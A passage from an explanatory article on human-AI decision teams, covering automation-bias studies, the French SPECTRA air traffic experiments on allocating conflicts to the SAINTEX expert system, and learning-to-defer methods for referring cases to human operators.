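A mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion*, shows how strong over-acceptance can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers rated 20% of mammograms correctly, compared with a baseline of about 80%. Expertise helped, but even very experienced readers dropped from 82% to 46% on a task that was part of their own job.

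Radiologists can also give AI advice too little weight. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve average performance for this reason. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own judgments.

The same group of people can both reject correct advice and follow wrong advice. In an experiment reported in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an aid called Caskade recommended a manoeuvre to the left or right. Participants followed it 75.3% of the time when it was correct and 56.6% of the time when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference, but not much. These rates cover all advice, including advice that participants would have agreed with anyway. Their judgement therefore improves on always following the aid only if the ratio of their rejection rates, for wrong advice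 over correct advice, exceeds the aid's odds of being right. Here the ratio is 43.4 to 24.7, or about 1.8. With that level of judgement, a person choosing between two options would do better to always follow any aid that is right more than about 64% of the time.

Wrong advice can also cancel the benefit of right advice. In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, 370 students assessed job applicants' résumés. They scored 68% without advice, 73% with correct advice and 58% with incorrect advice. Overall, the advice made no significant difference. If people reacted the same way at other error rates, the advice would have to be right about 70% of the time to leave them no worse off.

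### Remedies

Showing how the program reached its answer, the most obvious remedy, did little to protect clinicians from wrong advice in the medical experiments described earlier, and a supervision task gave a similar result. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with an aid that was right 75% of the time. For half of the missions, the aid also showed its calculations.

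Among students who saw no confidence labels, showing the calculations raised the acceptance of right advice from 85% to 91%. The rejection of wrong advice hardly moved, from 72% to 73%. These rates imply an overall accuracy of about 82% without the calculations and 86.5% with them. Both figures beat the aid alone. But the same students had scored 84% in 20 practice missions with no aid at all, so the plain version of the aid may not have helped them. (The comparison is rough, since practice came first.)

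Confidence labels are meant to address the weakness that transparency leaves by warning people when the advice is likely to be wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues told half the students whether the aid was "highly" confident, meaning right 90% of the time, or "somewhat" confident, meaning right 60% of the time. Students followed the highly confident advice more, whether it was right or wrong, and their overall accuracy did not improve. They had little to gain, because someone who followed all the 90% advice and otherwise relied on their own judgement would have scored about 86%, and students who saw the calculations already scored that without labels.

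Confidence labels may help more when they track the AI's errors closely. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AIs that were all 66% accurate but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better the separation, the more often a person and an AI together beat whichever performed better alone. The fitted trend implies a gain of about ten percentage points between confidence that carries no information and confidence that separates perfectly.

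Other designs change the AI's role or its timing, which often reduces one error while increasing the other. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that recommended an answer with one that analysed the case and one that argued the opposing side as a devil's advocate. The devil's advocate reduced over-acceptance and increased under-acceptance, while the recommender did the reverse. The analyst reduced both errors, but only when the AI performed poorly. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, letting people call up advice on demand instead of showing it immediately made no difference to overall accuracy. People with on-demand advice did worse when the AI was right, and their small improvement when it was wrong was not statistically significant.

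A more promising trial gave physicians a second opinion on the AI's advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) had 72 physicians assess six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half the physicians also saw the model's usual accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Like the second sensor in the power plant example, the traffic light adds evidence from outside the original program. But half the recommendations were wrong, and the benefit would probably be smaller where mistakes are rare. A warning based on other models will also miss any mistake that all the models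 share.

Designers can also drop the recommendation, or prepare the operator for it. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) asked 32 professional pilots to choose airports for emergency diversions in a flight simulator. One group received recommendations once the emergency began. Another had a display that showed possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight but made no recommendations. A third group had this display first and recommendations later, and a fourth had neither.

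In one scenario, Hamburg airport closed and the program recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, without accounting for other aircraft diverting there. Zhang and colleagues found that continuous support helped pilots consider factors that the program did not. Pilots who had both kinds of help also decided faster. The design is promising but not proven, because the study had 32 pilots spread over four versions. It addresses the failure that Layton and colleagues observed, in which people receive a suggestion before they have thought about the weather.

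Experience with a particular tool may matter as much as its design. *Trustworthy AI* (2025) studied air traffic controllers in the United Kingdom, whose existing tools are not always dependable. The controllers work safely because they have learned, from daily use and from colleagues, when each tool goes wrong and how to work around it. In terms of the arithmetic, they have learned to keep *a* high and *b* low. An update that changed when a tool fails would make some of that knowledge obsolete.

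### When the AI is much more accurate

Suppose the AI in the alarm example improves from 90% to 99%, while the operator stays at 80% and the errors remain independent.

| What the operator does | Pair's accuracy, AI right 90% of the time | Pair's accuracy, AI right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 80% | 80% |
| Adopts its answer in 70% of disagreements | 87% | 93.3% |
| Adopts 95% of right and 40% of wrong corrections | 93.9% | 98.5% |
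| Always follows the AI | 90% | 99% |
| Judges every disagreement correctly | 98% | 99.8% |

The discerning operator used to add 3.9 points to the AI's accuracy but now lowers it by half a point. The threshold has risen from 2.25 to almost 25, so an operator who still catches 60% of the wrong corrections can reject only about 2.4% of the right ones before accuracy falls below the AI's own. Even flawless judgement would add only 0.8 points.

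That judgement also becomes harder to exercise. In a thousand decisions, there are now 206 disagreements in which either the operator or the AI is right, and the AI is right in 198 of them. Operators who notice this will sensibly defer to the AI almost every time, so their final say will rarely change the decision.

So a general claim that a person will catch the AI's mistakes no longer justifies giving a human the final decision. The justification has to be more specific, such as how much harm the mistakes cause. At 99% accuracy, the discerning operator introduces about two errors for each one prevented, so the check is still worthwhile if the errors prevented are more than about twice as harmful as the ones introduced. This is plausible in air traffic control, where replacing a good turn with a slightly longer safe one wastes some fuel, but stopping a bad turn may prevent a collision.

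The operator may also have information that the AI lacks. An accuracy of 99% is an average, and accuracy may be far lower when a storm is missing from the program's data or a forecast is unreliable. To meet the higher threshold, an operator must reject few right corrections. Operators who override the AI only for reasons like these will do so, but those who act on a general feeling of doubt probably won't.

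A cardiology trial offers some support for keeping a specialist in this role. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of responses from the model AMIE. They usually identified these errors, and cardiologists working with the model made fewer errors overall. But the 6.5% excludes any fabrications that nobody noticed, and the trial did not test the model alone.

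If accuracy is the only aim, neither the operator nor the AI has to make the final decision alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Combining diagnoses from several people and several AI systems was more accurate than combining those from either group alone, because people and machines made different mistakes that tended to cancel out. Pooling uses the human's knowledge without asking the human to judge the AI. But it requires several independent answers before anyone acts, and an air traffic controller with two aircraft converging may have time for only one.

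## Who should decide which tasks the AI takes over?

An operator can inspect each answer from an advisory AI before using it. When the AI can also act on the process, someone has to decide, before there is an answer to inspect, whether the AI or the operator will handle the task. In the 1990s the Valenciennes engineers tried three ways of making that decision with French air traffic controllers. Experienced controllers disliked the method with the best safety figures.

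### Three kinds of allocation

In explicit allocation, a person decides which tasks the AI takes. Operators judge their own workload and the state of the process, and hand over tasks when they have too many. Lemoine and colleagues consider this fairly easy to build, but managing the allocation is extra work for someone who may already be overloaded.

In implicit allocation, a program assigns tasks to the operator or the AI. The operator does not have to choose, but the designers need a criterion that a computer can apply, such as a limit on workload. In the group's early laboratory test, the program kept the operator's workload between a minimum and a maximum, and the process ran close to its optimum.

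In assisted explicit allocation, a program proposes the division of tasks and a person can overrule it. If nobody objects, the proposal takes effect.

Allocation can also be reversible or irreversible, which the engineers call pre-emptive and non-pre-emptive. Marie-Pierre Lemoine, the first author of the 1996 paper, examined this in her doctoral thesis. Lemoine Pacaux (1998), in *Coopération Hommes-Machines dans les procédés complexes*, distinguishes four ways a task can change hands after someone has assigned it:

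- **The operator hands over a task they had kept**, usually because they are busier than they expected.
- **The operator takes a task back from the AI**, because its solution is poor or because the task belongs to a wider plan.
- **The program returns a task to the operator**, because events have gone beyond what the AI can handle. This is safe only if the AI never holds more work than the operator could take back.
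- **The program takes a task away from the operator.** The operator may have built other plans around the task, so Lemoine Pacaux would reserve this for extreme overload, when the operator is already making errors. Her group did not build it.

Who assigns tasks and whether assignments can be undone are separate design choices. A program could assign every task and still let the operator undo any assignment. The first air traffic experiment did not include that combination, which limits what its results can show.

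### SAINTEX and the overload rule

The first version of SAINTEX, the expert system from the crossing airliners example, could resolve only conflicts between two aircraft in level flight with no third aircraft nearby. It took over each of these conflicts whole, because the designers feared that splitting one would give the controller even more to keep track of.

In the explicit mode, shareable conflicts appeared in a special colour and the controller assigned them with a button. In the implicit mode, a program applied a rule:

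1. Estimate the demands that the current traffic places on the controller.
2. While the estimate is below a fixed ceiling, leave every conflict with the controller.
3. When it passes the ceiling, give SAINTEX the shareable conflict with the nearest deadline.
4. Treat the assignment as final. The controller can no longer give orders to those two aircraft.

Suppose the estimate passes the ceiling when there are two shareable conflicts, one that SAINTEX must act on within three minutes and one that can wait eight. SAINTEX receives the three-minute conflict, which makes sense because only the controller can resolve it after its deadline.

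The rule had two weaknesses. It measured task demands but not the controller's state, so a fresh expert and a tired beginner with the same traffic would get the same help. It also responded only to current demands. Lemoine and colleagues describe a controller who has time to spare and therefore keeps a shareable conflict. When a second conflict appears that SAINTEX cannot resolve, the controller has to take it and becomes overloaded, but cannot pass the first conflict to SAINTEX.

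### The SPECTRA V1 experiment

SPECTRA V1 paired one human controller with SAINTEX. Lemoine and colleagues report nine participants, but Millot and Vanderhaegen report fifteen. According to the thesis, the fifteen were nine certified controllers and six civil aviation engineers, whom Lemoine Pacaux calls trainees because they had little experience of controlling live traffic.

The certified controllers practised for two hours in the explicit mode. They then worked through three scenarios, first without help, then with explicit allocation and finally with implicit allocation. In each scenario, 40 to 50 aircraft an hour crossed a large imaginary sector, producing about 20 conflicts. The engineers wanted to overload the controllers because they would not need SAINTEX otherwise.

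Afterwards the controllers rated their workload with the Task Load Index (TLX), a questionnaire on six aspects: mental, physical and time demands, performance, effort and stress. They scored each aspect and then chose which aspect mattered more in each of the fifteen possible pairs. An aspect's weight is the number of times it was chosen, divided by fifteen.

Eight of the nine certified controllers reported the highest workload when working without the aid. Of those eight, four reported less workload under implicit allocation and four under explicit allocation. The aid therefore reduced the workload that most of them felt, but having a program allocate the tasks did not consistently reduce it further.

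Performance favoured the program more clearly. Lemoine and colleagues compared each aircraft's fuel consumption with its theoretical consumption, and counted how many conflicts ended in an air-miss, where aircraft came too close. Both aided modes did better than unaided work, and implicit allocation was the safest. Millot and Vanderhaegen break the safety result down further:

| Condition | Share of conflicts detected | Share of detected conflicts handled correctly | Overall reliability |
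|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Explicit allocation | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Implicit allocation | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

A controller has to detect a conflict before handling it, so overall reliability is the product of the other two columns. Under explicit allocation, for example, it is 0.97 × 0.88 = 0.85. (The unaided figures multiply to 0.74 rather than the listed value, presumably because of rounding.) Out of 100 conflicts, unaided controllers missed 11 and mishandled about 15 more. With explicit allocation they missed 3 and mishandled about 12, and with implicit allocation they missed 3 and mishandled about 5.

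The two aided modes therefore differed only in how well controllers handled the conflicts they had detected. According to Lemoine Pacaux, certified controllers had more time under implicit allocation to watch all the traffic and refine their solutions. The gain in detection may simply be due to SAINTEX colouring the shareable conflicts, since it had already found some of them for the controller.

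Millot and Vanderhaegen calculated detection scores using only the conflicts assigned to the human. Because SAINTEX took some of the easiest conflicts, the aided controllers were scored on a harder mix, and the table may understate how much it helped them.

The order of the runs works in the opposite direction. All the controllers worked unaided first, then with explicit allocation and finally with implicit allocation, so practice alone could have produced the same ranking. Changing the scenario each time stopped them from learning a particular traffic pattern, but they could still get better at using the simulator. Lemoine Pacaux accepts that this practice effect remains in the results.

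### Each group preferred the mode in which it did worse

The two groups also differed in a way that the pooled figures do not show. Certified controllers left far fewer conflicts unresolved under implicit allocation, while trainees did better under explicit allocation, but each group said it preferred the mode in which it did worse. Practice cannot explain the trainees' result, because their better run came before their worse one. Lemoine Pacaux attributes it to the explicit mode letting them give SAINTEX more conflicts, so that they could control the rest.

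The certified controllers acknowledged that implicit allocation was more efficient, but they were frustrated that they could not take a conflict back, even when they could see a better solution than SAINTEX's. They were also legally responsible for any error. *Integrating human factors in the design of intelligent systems* (Debernard, Guiost and colleagues, 2009) looks back on the experiments and similarly explains that controllers had limited trust in SAINTEX and wanted to be able to take back conflicts assigned to it. The way the engineers had divided the work into tasks also caused some of the trouble.

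These are mostly complaints about being unable to change an assignment, and a program that made the first choice but let the controller correct it would have resolved them. SPECTRA V1 could not test this because its only implicit mode was irreversible and its explicit mode was reversible. Certified controllers said they preferred the explicit mode, but this may have been more because it let them correct assignments than because it let them make them.

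A drawback of explicit allocation was the extra work it gave the controller. Besides resolving conflicts, the controller had to predict them, estimate the coming workload and divide the tasks, which in a real sector is largely the planning controller's job. This extra work is heaviest when the controller is busiest. A controller with six aircraft to turn has the most to gain from SAINTEX but the least time to select a conflict and check the proposed solution. The trainees liked implicit allocation because it relieved them of this extra work.

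### Giving the decision to the planning controller

The engineers concluded that someone other than the person who needs relief should allocate the tasks. They chose the planning controller, whose job already includes regulating the tactical controller's workload. SPECTRA V2 therefore had two human controllers working with SAINTEX instead of one.

SAINTEX had also improved slightly. It could now resolve some conflicts between an aircraft in level flight and one due to climb or descend, by ordering the change of level early.

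A second program, PLAF (short for *planification d'affectation*, or allocation planning), helped divide the tasks. PLAF predicted the tactical controller's tasks from the flight plans and looked for periods in which they would need more time than was available. It then assigned shareable conflicts from those periods to SAINTEX until the controller had enough time for the rest. Unlike the earlier rule, PLAF could hand over a conflict before the overload began. A screen between the two controllers showed the expected traffic, with lines joining aircraft in conflict and red zones marking periods of overload.

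| Condition | Who makes the first assignment | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | No allocation, since SAINTEX is absent | Nobody |
| Explicit | All conflicts start with the tactical controller | Either controller |
| Assisted explicit | PLAF | The planning controller only |

Three pairs of qualified controllers took part at the control centre in Reims. The scenarios used traffic based on real flights, at about 60 aircraft an hour, well above the permitted number. Each contained about 30 conflicts that only a human could resolve and six that were shareable, so the allocator had few decisions to make. (The controllers' estimate that SAINTEX handled about a third of the traffic looks high beside these numbers.) This time the engineers rotated the order of the conditions. Lemoine Pacaux counted how often each pair let two aircraft come closer than the permitted distance:

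| Condition | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 3 | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| Explicit | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Assisted explicit | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Practice does not explain this result. The pairs made a total of 9 errors in their first runs, 7 in their second and 10 in their third. But the numbers are small and the third pair hardly improved, so the totals depend heavily on the other two pairs.

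Fuel consumption and flight time through the sector did not differ clearly between the conditions, because controllers under such pressure concentrated on keeping aircraft apart. The TLX ratings showed no pattern, which Lemoine Pacaux attributes to the small number of participants or to poor training in the questionnaire. The controllers' answers suggested that SAINTEX had shifted the tactical controller's workload towards other tasks without reducing it.

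The planning controllers seemed well placed to allocate tasks. Every five minutes, both controllers rated the tactical controller's workload on a seven-point scale. The planning controller's ratings were somewhat higher and rose earlier, but otherwise followed the tactical controller's own. All the tactical controllers wanted the planning controller to allocate the tasks. However, the simulation made the job easier than it would be in practice, because it left out coordination with neighbouring sectors, which normally takes up much of a planning controller's time.

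PLAF's screen was less successful. Controllers found it too dense to read in the time they had. Lemoine and colleagues report that two out of three planning controllers used it to look for conflicts and follow the trend in traffic, but according to Lemoine Pacaux, controllers did not base allocation on it. If so, PLAF probably influenced the result mainly through the assignments it made by default.

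### More planning and easier cooperation

Lemoine Pacaux analysed what the controllers said and did during the runs to find out how the help had changed their work. She divided each run into about 600 units and coded each unit as a kind of mental activity, such as looking up information, making a decision or cooperating with a colleague.

| What she measured | Unaided | Explicit | Assisted explicit |
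|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions that changed an aircraft's path | 48% | 31% | 33% |
| Interventions that sorted the flight strips | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Decisions prompted by a conspicuous event | 21% | 14% | 15% |
| Human cooperation spent on building a shared picture | 25% | 13% | 13% |

Lemoine Pacaux concludes that the controllers anticipated more when they had help. They spent more of their effort arranging the strips, which is a form of planning, and made fewer decisions in reaction to whatever had just caught their attention. The two humans also cooperated more easily, because they needed less talk to establish what was going on and more of their cooperation dealt directly with their goals. When PLAF proposed the allocation, they arranged strips and cooperated about goals even more.

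She suggests that the benefit came from a lighter mental load and from displays that gave both controllers the same information. The TLX ratings do not support the first explanation. The second is plausible, but the displays and the task allocation changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

Disagreement made up 10% of cooperation with the machines in the explicit condition, compared with 3% in the assisted condition. Lemoine Pacaux infers that controllers criticise SAINTEX more when they take part in allocating its tasks. The tactical controllers fit this account, since their disagreement fell from 13% to 4% when they lost the right to allocate. The planning controllers fit it less well, since their disagreement also fell, from 7% to 3%, even though they kept that right. A program's proposal may itself make people less inclined to object, which could indicate smoother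 cooperation or complacency.

Heavy traffic also drew attention away from the machines. As the load rose from medium to high, cooperation with the machines fell from 12% to 8% of the humans' activity, while cooperation between the humans grew from 19% to 22%. This is a problem if a person has to hand over each task, because people may attend less to the AI when they most need its help.

### Was the group right to abandon implicit allocation?

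SPECTRA V2 had no purely implicit mode. Lemoine Pacaux describes that mode as effective but insufficient, because controllers seemed to lose their grip on the situation and unexpected tasks could still overload them. Taken alone, however, the group's own SPECTRA V1 results favor letting the program decide, since moving from explicit to implicit allocation cut the failure rate from 15% to 8%.

There is reason to doubt those figures because the order of the runs was not controlled and the trainees had the opposite result. The certified controllers' dislike of the mode is a weak reason to reject the figures, since they worked more safely in it, although in daily use they might have found ways to avoid it.

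The simulations were too orderly to reveal the main danger of irreversible allocation. It does the most harm when something happens that the program did not predict, such as a storm or an engine failure, because the controller is responsible for the aircraft but cannot give it orders. The controllers said that SAINTEX could work only in ideal conditions. An experiment without unexpected events will make irreversible allocation look safer than it is.

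This is an argument against making assignments irreversible, and it leaves open who should make them first. A program that assigns tasks by default, but that a person can overrule, keeps most of what made implicit allocation attractive. SPECTRA V2 gives this arrangement some support, since assisted explicit allocation produced the fewest errors, but no experiment tested whether the arrangement is better than implicit allocation. The error counts in SPECTRA V2 were also measured with different sectors, traffic and staffing from the reliability figures in SPECTRA V1.

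In SPECTRA V2, a second person, who was not busy resolving conflicts, had the right to overrule PLAF. A single operator would face the further difficulty of reviewing the program's proposals alongside all their other work. Correcting a proposal should take less effort than dividing the tasks from scratch, but neither SPECTRA experiment tested this with one person.

### Handing over the right tasks

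SAINTEX could resolve only simple conflicts and marked them, so whoever allocated them mainly had to judge whether the tactical controller needed relief. Lemoine and colleagues found that safety improved when SAINTEX took a larger share of the conflicts, as one would expect if it rarely failed at those it accepted. A current AI may attempt almost any task, including some it does badly, so the allocator also has to predict, before seeing an answer, whether the human or the AI will do better.

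The alarm example from the discussion of advice can illustrate how much this matters. The operator names the cause correctly 80% of the time and the AI 90%. Suppose three-quarters of the alarms are routine, and the AI gets 97% of these right but only 69% of the unusual ones, which still averages 90%. The operator gets 80% of both kinds right.

| How the operator divides the alarms | Share of causes named correctly |
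|---|---|
| Keeps all of them | 80% |
| Hands over half at random | 85% |
| Hands over all of them | 90% |
| Hands over the routine ones and keeps the unusual ones | 92.75% |
| Keeps the routine ones and hands over the unusual ones | 77.25% |

Handing over the alarms that look difficult, as in the last row, leaves the pair worse off than either agent alone. It is an easy mistake to make because it seems natural. If the operator correctly recognises a fraction *s* of each kind of alarm and hands over the ones judged routine, the score is 77.25 + 15.5*s*, which exceeds the AI's 90% only when *s* is above about 0.82. An operator who sorts four alarms out of five correctly would therefore do slightly better, on accuracy alone, to hand over everything.

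Even perfect sorting reaches only 92.75%, whereas an operator who saw the AI's answers and judged every disagreement correctly would reach 98%. An operator who doesn't check each answer gives up that difference to save time.

A program that allocates tasks by workload alone can give them to the wrong agent, just as an operator who sorts badly can. The SPECTRA rule gave SAINTEX the conflict with the nearest deadline without checking whether SAINTEX would handle it better than the controller. This was safe only because the engineers had already restricted the shareable conflicts to those that SAINTEX could resolve.

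## How can a computer work out the division of tasks?

Programs that divide tasks differ mainly in the information they need. SPECTRA's threshold rule needed only an estimate of the controller's task demands and a list of the conflicts that SAINTEX could resolve. Other programs predict the operator's next action, measure how well the process is running, or estimate whether the operator or the AI is more likely to be right about a particular case. More information allows a better division of tasks, but only if it is accurate.

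### Predicting what the operator will do

When a person and a computer work on similar tasks side by side, both may take on the same task and leave another undone. The person can prevent this by telling the computer what they are about to do, but this adds work. Revesman and Greenstein (1986), in *Application of a Mathematical Model of Human Decisionmaking for Human-Computer Communication*, proposed that the computer instead predict the person's actions and choose its own to complement them.

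*Validation and application of a model of human decision making* (1983), a thesis from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, describes a model that predicts a person's actions in two stages. It first estimates, for each task, the probability that the person has noticed that the task needs attention. It then uses those probabilities to calculate the person's best action at that moment, which the computer takes as its prediction.

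The subjects monitored machines for failures in a simulated sheet-metal plant. Suppose two presses have failed, and the model gives a probability of 0.9 that the operator has noticed the first failure and 0.2 for the second. It predicts that the operator will go to the first press, so the computer deals with the second. If the prediction is wrong, both agents work on the second press and the first stays broken.

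The full model predicted nearly 85% of actions correctly. In a further experiment, performance was significantly better when the computer used the model than when it did not. Revesman and Greenstein likewise found that the model significantly improved the human's performance without making the computer's worse.

The predictions may not need to be very accurate. In *Two Simulation Studies Investigating Means of Human-Computer Communication for Dynamic Task Allocation*, Greenstein and Revesman (1986) found that a model with only modest predictive power could improve the whole system's performance. The value of having people announce their plans depended on how long the announcement took.

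Lemoine and colleagues were less optimistic in 1996, calling the idea enticing but hardly feasible at the time because modelling human decisions had proved so difficult. The two judgements are compatible, since the plant operator mainly had to choose which machine to attend to, whereas an air traffic controller can turn either aircraft, change an aircraft's altitude or wait. The second stage also assumes that people act optimally on what they have noticed, which is least likely when they are overloaded. Even if the computer predicted the operator's actions perfectly, it would be left with the remaining tasks, whether or not it could do them well.

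### Adjusting the division while the process runs

In 1988, Patrick Millot and his colleague Kamoun published a method that needs no model of the operator's decisions. It suits continuous processes, in which someone has to keep many variables, such as temperatures and flows, close to their targets. According to Lemoine and colleagues, the program changes the number of variables each agent controls, step by step, to find the division that performs best. It must also keep the operator's workload between a minimum and a maximum.

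Suppose the operator controls eight of twelve temperatures and the AI controls four. The program transfers one more to the AI, and the average deviation from the targets shrinks, so the program transfers another. It stops when a further transfer no longer helps or when the operator's workload reaches the minimum set to prevent underload. This minimum may reduce performance, because the program would leave some temperatures with the operator even if the AI could control all twelve better.

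The Valenciennes group used this method in its early laboratory test, in which the process ran close to its optimum. The experimenters disturbed the simulated process, and the operator and the AI had to correct the resulting errors.

The search depends on a measure of performance that responds quickly to a change in the division. A temperature's drift from its target provides one within minutes, but in an air traffic sector, a poor division of conflicts may go unnoticed until two aircraft come too close. When the group moved to air traffic control, SPECTRA's rule kept the workload ceiling but did not search for the best division.

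That rule also ignored differences between operators. To account for these differences, Rencken and Durrant-Whyte (1993), in *A quantitative model for adaptive task allocation in human-computer interfaces*, continually measured how fast the human and the computer completed tasks and how often each made errors. Whenever a new task arrived, their program predicted whether the person could finish all current tasks before the next one came. If not, it activated the computer's help. They built the method into a working surveillance system.

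Suppose four tasks are waiting and the next will probably arrive in 40 seconds. An operator who has recently been taking 12 seconds per task needs 48 seconds to finish them, so gets help. A fresher colleague who takes 9 seconds per task needs only 36 seconds, so gets no help.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that also considers which agent is more likely to be right about each case. The program learns to answer cases and, at the same time, to recognise those it should pass to a person. It passes on a case *x* when

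*A*(*x*) > *P*(*x*) + *c*

where *A*(*x*) is the expected loss if the AI answers, *P*(*x*) is the expected loss if the person answers, and *c* is the cost of the person's attention. If every wrong answer costs 1 and every right answer costs nothing, the expected loss is simply the probability of being wrong.

Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of misidentifying the cause of an alarm, the operator has a 20% chance, and *c* is 0.05. Since 0.30 is greater than 0.20 + 0.05, the operator gets the alarm. If the AI's chance of error were 22%, it would keep the alarm even though the operator is slightly more accurate, because a two-point improvement would not be worth the interruption.

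Researchers choose different values for *c*. The standard version of the method, as Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) describe it in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, adds no penalty for using the expert's attention. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) sets the penalty for consulting an expert at a tenth of the penalty for an error in some tests and at 0.05 in another.

The program has to learn from past cases how likely each agent is to be right. Suppose an alarm has three possible causes. An ordinary classifier gives each cause a share of a total of 1 and chooses the cause with the largest share. A program that learns to defer has a fourth output, "defer", which competes with the three causes for the same total. For each past case, training tries to minimise

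−log(share of the true cause) − *r* × log(share of "defer")

where *r* is 1 if the expert got that case right and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards the program for giving a large share to the true cause. The second rewards it for giving a large share to "defer", but only on cases the expert got right. In use, the program defers when no cause has a larger share than "defer". Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag derived this formula in 2020. They showed that minimising it leads to the same division of cases as minimising the number of errors, which is hard to do directly.

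For example, suppose that for a certain kind of alarm, the three causes are responsible 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and the expert is right 80% of the time. Training pushes the shares for the three causes and "defer" towards 60 : 30 : 10 : 80, or about 33%, 17%, 6% and 44%. "Defer" has the largest share, as it should, because the expert is right more often than an AI that always names the most likely cause.

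For every training case, the method needs the information the AI had, the true answer and the expert's answer. Medical image collections can provide all three, but records of a supervised process often can't. After a controller turns one of two converging aircraft, nobody finds out whether turning the other would have been better. The records also show only what the person who handled the conflict did, not what someone else would have done.

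### Why workload changes the answer

The deferral rule considers each case separately, which causes trouble when the operator's accuracy depends on how many cases they receive. Suppose there are ten cases, and the AI is right on 80% of them. The operator's accuracy is 1.00 minus 0.05 for each case taken, so someone who takes *n* cases is right on a fraction 1.00 − 0.05*n* of them. The expected number of correct answers is

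0.8 × (10 − *n*) + *n* × (1.00 − 0.05*n*) = 8 + 0.2*n* − 0.05*n*²

| Cases the operator takes | Operator's accuracy on each | Expected correct answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 8.00 |
| 1 | 95% | 8.15 |
| 2 | 90% | 8.20 |
| 3 | 85% | 8.15 |
| 4 | 80% | 8.00 |
| 5 | 75% | 7.75 |

The operator and the AI together get the most cases right when the operator takes two. With three, the operator still beats the AI on each case, by 85% to 80%, but the pair gets fewer right in total. Moving the third case from the AI to the operator gains 0.05 correct answers, but it also lowers the operator's accuracy by 0.05 on each of the other two cases. A program that compared the agents one case at a time would keep moving cases to the operator until the operator was no better than the AI. That happens at four cases, where the pair does no better than the AI alone.

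The attention cost *c* can correct this if it equals the harm to the operator's other cases, which here is 0.05 for the second case and 0.10 for the third. Any fixed value between 0.05 and 0.10 would also give the right answer in this example. But the right value would change if the operator tired faster or the cases were harder, so the program needs information on how accuracy changes with load.

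### The radar experiment

Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, built this effect into the rule and tested it with people. Their AI receives a batch of objects on a radar screen and estimates the probability that each is hostile. It then either classifies each object itself or refers it to the operator, who judges it without seeing the AI's estimate.

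The method gives each object a referral index, which is the AI's expected cost of classifying it minus the operator's, with any fixed cost of referral added to the operator's side. The operator's expected cost depends on how many objects they receive. The program then works out the division as follows:

1. Choose a possible load, such as seven objects.
2. Calculate the index of every object at that load.
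3. Select the seven objects with the highest indices and add those indices together.
4. Repeat for every permitted load, and use the load with the highest total.

Kaza and colleagues prove that referring the seven objects with the highest indices gives the lowest expected cost. This is because, once the load is fixed, referring an object lowers the expected cost by exactly that object's index, whichever other objects the program refers.

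In the experiment, missing a hostile object cost 12 points, a false alarm cost 8, and a referral cost nothing. The participants had a decision tree to follow. Someone who followed it perfectly would correctly identify 87% of hostile objects and wrongly call 4.6% of the others hostile. These rates give the following indices for three objects:

| AI's probability that the object is hostile | AI's expected cost | Operator's expected cost | Referral index |
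|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| 40% | 4.80 | 0.84 | 3.96 |
| 95% | 0.40 | 1.50 | −1.10 |

The operator helps most with the object the AI is least certain about. The AI should keep the third object, even though its decision tree is cruder than the operator's, because an operator who starts from scratch would miss 13% of hostile objects.

A first experiment measured how load affected accuracy. The 18 participants in the analysis each worked through 24 two-minute rounds, with 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects per round. The computer randomly classified any objects they left unfinished. The results roughly matched a model in which a person takes 12 seconds per object, completes up to ten, and leaves the rest to chance. In this model, a person given 15 objects identifies 75% of the hostile ones, with 20% false alarms, slightly worse than the AI's 81% and 18%. The drop in accuracy can therefore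 come largely from running out of time, without any decline in judgement.

Kaza and colleagues had excluded ten other participants for completing less than 55% of their tasks. These were probably among the people whom heavy loads affected most, so the estimates may be too optimistic for some operators.

A second experiment, with 14 different participants in the analysis, compared the new method with "blind" referral, which used the same estimates to set the load at seven objects out of thirty but picked the seven at random. The new method usually referred nine or fewer objects, chosen by their indices, and had a significantly lower cost. The average reduction was almost seven times as large as its spread between participants, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

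The experiment shows that choosing the right objects to refer is much better than choosing at random. Kaza and colleagues used only simulations to test whether adjusting the load from batch to batch also helps. In those simulations, the new method's cost was at least 15% lower than that of blind referral. A third method, which always referred the same number of objects but chose them by index, did almost as well as the new one. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing which objects to refer, at least when the best load varies little.

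### When the estimates are wrong

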